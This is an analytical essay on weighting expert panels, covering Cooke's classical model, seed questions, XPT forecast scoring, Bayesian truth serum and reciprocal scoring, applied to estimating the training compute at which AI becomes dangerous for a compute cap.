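Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether weighting experts unequally is worthwhile. According to Hanea and Nane, Cooke holds that his method follows from four principles (accountability, empirical testing, neutrality and fairness), and that anyone who accepts them but rejects the method must say what further condition the method violates. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so. Cooke's argument does not answer the demand for experiments. The validation record comes from panels that analysts assembled for other purposes, and it covers predictions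 of seeds, almost never of the targets that the panels were meant to estimate.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi offer a stronger reply. They shuffled the answers among the members of each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, scores should vary just as much after shuffling. By chance, the original panel's average accuracy should have exceeded the 95% quantile of the shuffled results in two or three studies. It did so in 20, so experts do differ in skill.

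Equal weighting can be the better choice even when experts differ in performance, if ten seed questions are too few to show reliably who is better. Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that these differences undermine equal weighting therefore does not follow.

The method's users have also found that it does not always help. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied it to 58 participants from the Great Barrier Reef exercise, who had worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions with known outcomes. The median group's accuracy was 0.36 under equal weighting and no higher under any form of performance weighting. Only information improved, rising from 1.14 to between 1.56 and 1.68 when the researchers optimised the cut-off or used item weights. In some groups, the optimised weights made the combined best estimate worse than the median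 participant's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". They think the main benefit of seeds is showing which combination best represents the uncertainty, even if that is the equally weighted one.

### Ice sheets in 2300

Analysts have used the classical model on questions whose answers won't be known for decades or centuries. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The experts met in two workshops in 2018, one in the United States and one in Britain. They gave quantiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge, under warming that levelled off at either 2°C or 5°C.

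The experts also answered 16 seeds from their own field. The briefing note, reprinted in the study's *Supplementary Information*, gives an example from the team's earlier panel, in which experts were asked how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost, on average, in 2009/10. A specialist might estimate that from general knowledge of the region's climate. The method assumes that the same skill helps experts predict the collapse of an Antarctic ice sheet by 2300, but the seeds cannot test this.

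The researchers excluded two experts who had misread the questions. The other 20 had accuracy scores from about 0.00000001 to 0.52, and eight scored above 0.01.

| Combination | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all 20 experts | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Performance weights, eight experts | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Performance weights, best two experts | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

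The best-scoring cut-off would have left only two experts, so the researchers chose 0.01 to represent more views. This barely lowered the score. Under 5°C of warming, the eight experts' combined median for 2300 was 2.25 metres, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 9.88 metres.

Deciding whom to include mattered more than weighting those who remained. In a calculation that treated the ice-sheet processes as independent, the median for 2300 was 4.1 metres with equal weights for all 20 experts and 2.5 metres with weights for the best two. Among the eight who passed the cut-off, equal and performance weights gave nearly the same median, 2.1 and 2.0 metres. (These figures leave out a small baseline rise that the published median includes.)

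The choice of seeds can decide which experts are included. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the optimised weights for this panel using every possible set of 13 of its 16 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. The eight-expert combination was steadier, and dropping any one seed left its accuracy between 0.29 and 0.66. On the team's earlier panel, performance weights easily beat equal weights in-sample but did slightly worse than equal weights in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation.

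When a few experts have most of the weight, a misunderstanding by any one of them also distorts the combined answer more. During the second workshop, the organisers noticed that "discharge" was ambiguous, because some of the ice that flows into the sea already displaces water and so does not raise sea level. Four experts had included that ice. One of them had a large weight, so the researchers used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures. With equal weights, that expert's figures would have made up only a twentieth of the combined answer.

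## Setting weights when the question has never resolved

The ice-sheet panel could at least draw its seed questions from the experts' own field. Organisers who weight experts by performance assume that those who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. Nobody can check this when the target is the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, because that question has never resolved. Organisers can only pick seed questions that seem to need the same skill.

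Badly chosen seed questions can make the combined estimate less accurate than a simple average. Suppose ten experts' medians scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, the average of all ten has a standard error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the organisers instead split all the weight equally between the two experts who scored best on an irrelevant test, they discard eight useful opinions and the standard error rises to about 1.4.

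### Seeds about compute

The table proposes five kinds of seed question. The grades are judgements, not measurements.

| Seed question | Resemblance to the target | Supply of reliable answers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model whose figure is about to appear | Same unit, different skill | Small | Poor |
| Benchmark score of a model with known training compute | Right subject, but reversed | Large | Fair |
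| Compute saved by better algorithms over a stated period | Covers part of the target | Small | Fair |
| Compute at which an existing capability first appeared | Very close | Small | Fair |
| Compute at which small test models gain a capability | Very close, at a much smaller scale | As large as the budget allows | Good |

Questions about the compute of particular models are the easiest to write. The organisers ask experts for quantiles in log10 FLOP shortly before a developer or research group publishes the figure. But an expert can know how many chips a company bought and have no idea what a model trained on them could do. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which scores a detailed scenario that the group had published a year earlier, gave less weight to compute forecasts for a similar reason. Seven of the scenario's 15 quantitative predictions were compute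 forecasts, but most of the group's uncertainty about timing comes from how much capability a given amount of compute produces, which is also what a compute panel has to estimate.

Developers also rarely disclose training compute, so the "true" answer to such a seed question would usually be someone's estimate. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", was that no training run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as a larger run. An expert's score could therefore depend on whose estimate the organisers used.

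An uncertain answer can make a seed impossible to score. Suppose the best estimate for a model is 10^26.6 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10^26.1 to 10^27.1. If an expert gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 10^26, 10^26.5 and 10^27 FLOP, the true figure could fall into any of three of the four bins those quantiles define. Organisers should drop such seeds, or calculate the score for each plausible answer and report how much it varies.

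Models with downloadable weights are more useful, because their developers often publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Pre-training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Organisers can give experts this figure and the model's date, then ask them to predict the model's score on a test that nobody has yet run.

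Benchmark seed questions like these resolve quickly and concern the relationship between compute and capability, but experts must estimate capability from compute, which is the reverse of the target question. Organisers can fix this by asking for the smallest training compute of any model released by a certain date that scores at least 50% on the benchmark. The answers then have the same unit and format as answers to the target question, as Hanea and Nane recommend.

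But benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored survey predictions of AI results for the end of 2025. One of the benchmarks, OSWorld, tests whether AI can use a computer. Its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model, but Epoch AI's tests gave at most 18.7%. A seed should therefore name the evaluator and fix the version of the test in advance.

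Seeds about algorithms would ask how much less compute the best method at one date needs to reach the same result as the best method at an earlier date. The model question's test is a threefold saving of this kind, so the skill is clearly relevant. An independent laboratory could find the answer by running both methods, but it could probably afford only small runs, and the saving may shrink or grow at larger scales. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so the published record understates what they can do.

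Asking how much training compute it took for existing capabilities to first appear comes closest to the target question. For example, early versions of GPT-3 improved sharply at arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But experts may remember such figures, and the first known success gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. Every capability on the list has also appeared at a level of compute that developers could afford, so experts who always expect capabilities to come early will score well, and those who answer "never" will always be wrong. To avoid this, organisers would have to choose capabilities before anyone knows whether they will appear.

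Small experiments could solve most of these problems. The organisers would train ten models at each of several sizes and ask experts, before they see the results, to estimate the smallest compute at which at least one of the ten passes a stated test. This applies the definition of danger-onset compute on a small scale, and the organisers can include tests for capabilities that never appear. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, ten runs of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $10,000. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is testing forecasts of cause and effect in a similar way, using a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed.

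The experiments would still leave a gap of perhaps six orders of magnitude between the largest test model and the target. An expert who predicts the small models well has shown skill, but that skill might depend on patterns that don't hold at larger scales. This doubt is stronger for every other seed in the table.

### How the XPT's forecasts turned out

The XPT's short-run questions offer a partial test of whether seeds could distinguish experts from superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample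 of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI, though, the groups differed a lot. The table shows the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what later happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
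| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI, but the experts were less surprised. The unexpectedly fast progress is probably the common cause of all four outcomes, so they are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 0.2% on the experts' figures and 0.003% on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four outcomes count as only one observation, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

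The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their lead on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the field. If so, the choice of subjects for the seed questions could determine which group scores better.

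Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Seed questions like these reward people who expect little change, so they would be a poor guide to whom to trust about a capability that might appear suddenly.

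### What the missing correlation shows

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, and none were statistically significant. Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would therefore have produced roughly the same risk estimates as equal weighting, with more noise from relying on fewer people.

This doesn't mean that worried and unworried participants are equally likely to be right. One camp could be badly mistaken about 2100 without making unusual errors about hydrogen prices in 2024. Forecasting skill may also carry over to long-run questions, but the institute can't test that until it can score the long-run forecasts. Skilled forecasters might be better than others on average at judging long-run risk and still disagree about it.

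The study could also have missed a weak relationship. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If real skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted its AI benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AI will transform the world, because some think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress. Experts on a compute panel might also disagree about how benchmark scores relate to dangerous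 capabilities.

### More recent track records

The survey had 421 respondents, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress and thought it could end very badly. Some also gave 80% intervals.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
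| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome (the OSWorld share may have been calculated before the score was corrected). That is far better than the Australian aircraft specialists did, but only between a third and two-fifths of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

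The same people were less successful at predicting dangerous capabilities. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High during the year, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had thought that models would not give non-experts meaningful help. They did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy, where they gave probabilities of 60% and 65% to increases from Low to Medium, and both increases happened. A good median on FrontierMath did not come with a good forecast for biology, which is a small reason not to rely on benchmark seeds. But OpenAI first applied the High rating as a precaution, so the outcome depended partly on how cautious the company would be.

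In the comparison where superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, Todd also found that the public did about as badly as superforecasters and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

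Todd's ranking depends on which forecasts it included. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. When the AI Futures Project graded the whole scenario, it found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace if each category of prediction counted equally, 75% if it averaged the individual predictions, and 84% if it took their median. A compute panel would also have to choose how to combine scores on several kinds of seed into one weight.

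Some seed questions do not show which group is more accurate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Both groups made nearly the same mistake, so this seed question would leave their relative weights unchanged.

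Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in other fields have kept underestimating it, though some experts deny there is a problem. A good general forecasting record is therefore a weak reason to give superforecasters extra weight on a compute panel. The recent record supports giving AI experts at least as much weight as superforecasters, but is too limited to justify a precise ratio.

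### Equal weights and truth serum

Equal weighting is the obvious choice when no seed question is convincing. It needs no test, nobody can manipulate it after seeing the answers, and it lets independent errors cancel. But recruitment then determines how much influence each group has. AI experts have 80% of the influence on a panel of eight experts and two superforecasters, but only 20% if those numbers are swapped. Organisers could instead give each group half the weight, but they would still be choosing which groups count. Equal weighting also does nothing to reduce an error that everyone shares.

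In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers without knowing the truth, which he called Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave your answer / share that people predicted)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

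The predicted share in the first formula is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of a panel says that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP, but the predicted share was 15%. Each person who gave that answer receives an information score of ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The other 70% had a predicted share of 85%, so they each receive ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Anyone who predicted exactly 30% and 70% receives the highest possible prediction score, which is zero. Someone who predicted 10% and 90% scores −0.15.

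The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected, because private knowledge tends to produce them. People treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who sincerely hold a view expect it to be more common than those who don't. Under the theory's assumptions, if everyone else answers honestly, a respondent gets the best expected score by answering honestly too.

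Prelec later used the same idea to find correct answers. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many will wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. More people then answer "no" than the group predicted, so the method selects "no" even if most people said "yes". According to MIT News, this "surprisingly popular" rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

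All those questions had answers that some participants could know, but perhaps nobody knows how much training compute makes AI dangerous. If every expert has read the same mistaken scaling study, the rule has no informed minority to find, and the experts can all earn good scores for predicting one another's error. The original theory also assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. But sceptics and worried forecasters in the XPT and the 2023 project started from very different views of how the world changes.

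Recruitment affects this method too. An organiser who invites more AI safety researchers than the panel expects will make early danger "surprisingly popular" without any new evidence. Truth serum should not determine experts' weights, though it might help reveal whether they are hiding an unpopular opinion, perhaps because their employers would dislike it.

### Predicting each other's forecasts

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If each team believes the other is trying to forecast accurately, the best way to predict the other's median is to try to forecast accurately too.

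They use three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, to show how this can go wrong. The three must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. Serious modelling would give 500 million, a quick internet search 100 million, and no effort zero. They can win with any of these answers, including zero, as long as all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The method therefore needs forecasters whom others expect to make an effort.

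Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public made forecasts for the end of that month on ten subjects, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for Brier-scored accuracy, another could win them for coming closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a third entered a random draw. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

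| Basis for the prize | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for the best guess and clearly better than no incentive, but it did slightly worse across the full set of quantiles (p = 0.03). This matters for a compute panel because a cap depends on the low quantiles. The panel of 17 superforecasters had a median error of −0.87 on the best guess, so participants were predicting the answers of an accurate group. No experiment of this kind can show how the method performs when the target group is wrong.

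The mathematics of the paper makes that weakness clear. Each forecaster receives a private estimate that is correct on average and chooses a forecast f to balance two costs, α × (f − truth)² for missing the truth and π × (f − others' average)² for missing the other forecasts. The best choice is

f = (α × expected truth + π × expected average of others) / (α + π)

If all the private estimates are unbiased, the two expected values are the same, and everyone reports an honest best guess. If a misleading study then makes every estimate two orders of magnitude too high, all the forecasts rise by the same amount and the distances between them don't change. Everyone collects the same prize as before, so reciprocal scoring can't detect or penalize an error that the whole panel shares.

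It can also penalize the one expert who avoids an error the others share. An expert who believes that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP but expects the others to say 10^28 would report 10^27 if accuracy and the prize mattered equally to them. With a large prize, they would report a figure close to 10^28. If superforecasters were the target group, participants would also have an incentive to copy any tendency superforecasters have to underestimate AI.

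Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they learn. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. With ten people, it is 35%. But on a compute panel, the most important evidence might be an unpublished training method known only to employees of one company. The other team would almost certainly miss it, so an employee could earn more by ignoring it in their forecast.

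The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who best predicted one another's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites this as one of three reasons for preferring superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to experts'. The other two are signs of pessimism among people who gave high estimates and "scant evidence" on track records.

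The argument for low estimates is weaker than it looks because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose a panel's median estimate is 1%, and that one member believes 1% and another believes 10%. If both guess that the panel agrees with them, the first is exactly right and the second is ten times too high. The first member has shown only that their opinion is typical. To test for anything more, the institute would have to compare how well people with the same opinion predict the panel.

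Good forecasting records elsewhere aren't clearly associated with low estimates of AI risk either. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which did well in a separate forecasting competition, had both given higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that belonging to the same communities might explain the pattern.

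*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Slow feedback is a good reason to use reciprocal scoring to encourage effort, but it doesn't make agreement with the panel evidence of accuracy. A compute panel therefore shouldn't convert reciprocal scores into weights.

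### Agreed early indicators

Organisers can instead adjust the weights as events unfold. The opposing groups first agree on cruxes, as in the 2023 project that Hadshar summarises, and pick those that will resolve soon and on which their predictions differ. When a crux resolves, organisers change each group's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

For example, two groups start with half the weight each. One gives an 80% chance that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will complete a month-long research project alone by 2028, and the other gives 10%. If a model does so, the first group's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If no model does, that group's weight falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

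This is the only one of these methods that can penalise an error the whole panel shares, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the panel thinks. But a shared error lowers everyone's scores without changing their relative weights. If both groups gave the project a 5% chance and it happened, both would score badly and their relative weights would stay the same. The organisers should then ask everyone to reconsider.

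Some indicators also provide much stronger evidence in one direction than the other. On the XPT's question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a "yes" by 2030 and domain experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

A compute panel would have to wait years for most indicators to resolve, and a compute cap might prevent some from ever resolving. An indicator may also be irrelevant, since someone can predict research projects well and still be wrong about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the people who forecast AI benchmarks most accurately in its LEAP survey and see what they believe about other topics. If they agree about how much compute makes AI dangerous, that would be better evidence than anything the XPT has produced so far.

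### How far the weights move the answer

An invented example shows how much is at stake. One group of experts has a distribution for danger-onset compute with a median of 10^26.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Another has a median of 10^30 and a standard deviation of 2. Both distributions are normal in log10 FLOP. The chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP is 36.9% for the first group and 2.3% for the second. If w is the first group's weight, the combined chance is

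w × 36.9% + (1 − w) × 2.3%

| First group's weight | Chance below 10^24 | Chance below 10^25 | Chance below 10^26 | 10% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 10^26.1 | 10^29.4 |
| 50% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 10^25.2 | 10^28.0 |
| 80% | 4% | 13% | 30% | 10^24.8 | 10^26.9 |

The chance that a cap of 10^26 FLOP is too high more than triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the experts' opinions are the same in both. If negotiators accepted a 10% chance of setting the cap too high, they could set it about twenty times as high using the top row as using the bottom row.

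The XPT results could support quite different weights. Suppose the first group consists of AI experts and the second of superforecasters. The two were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, which suggests equal weights and a 20% chance that danger begins below 10^26. The four AI outcomes, counted as a single observation, favour the experts by nearly 3 to 1, which would give them about 74% of the weight and raise the chance to 28%. Counting the outcomes as four independent observations would give the experts over 98% of the weight and raise the chance to 36%. An organiser could defend either of the first two choices, and should choose before seeing either group's answers about compute.

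### Should the groups appear separately?

Publishing only the combined distribution would hide the disagreement. With equal weights, the example's median is 10^28, which is neither group's best guess. Negotiators who distrusted the organisers' weights couldn't apply their own. Publishing each group's distribution would let them do so, and would let later researchers check which group came closer.

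But publishing separate results lets people choose the one they like. A government that wanted a loose cap could cite the superforecasters and mention their excellent records on elections and wars, while a campaign for a strict cap could cite the AI experts. Publishing by group could also deepen the division between the groups, since one XPT participant suspected that strong team identities had made people more stubborn. In a panel of ten, readers might also work out who gave which answer.

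The labels "superforecaster" and "domain expert" can also exaggerate the difference between the groups. On biological catastrophe, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* puts the median superforecaster at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the domain experts, so a substantial minority of experts was at least as optimistic. A chart with one curve per group would make the two look like separate schools of thought.

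The case for reporting the groups separately is stronger, because selective quotation is easier to counter than hidden disagreement. If the groups are large enough to protect anonymity, organisers should publish each group's distribution and the spread of individual answers within it. They should also publish a combined distribution that gives each group half the weight, with the weights fixed beforehand, and a table like the one above showing the results for other weights. Negotiators who need a single number would have one, and anyone who quoted a more convenient figure would have to say which weight produced it.
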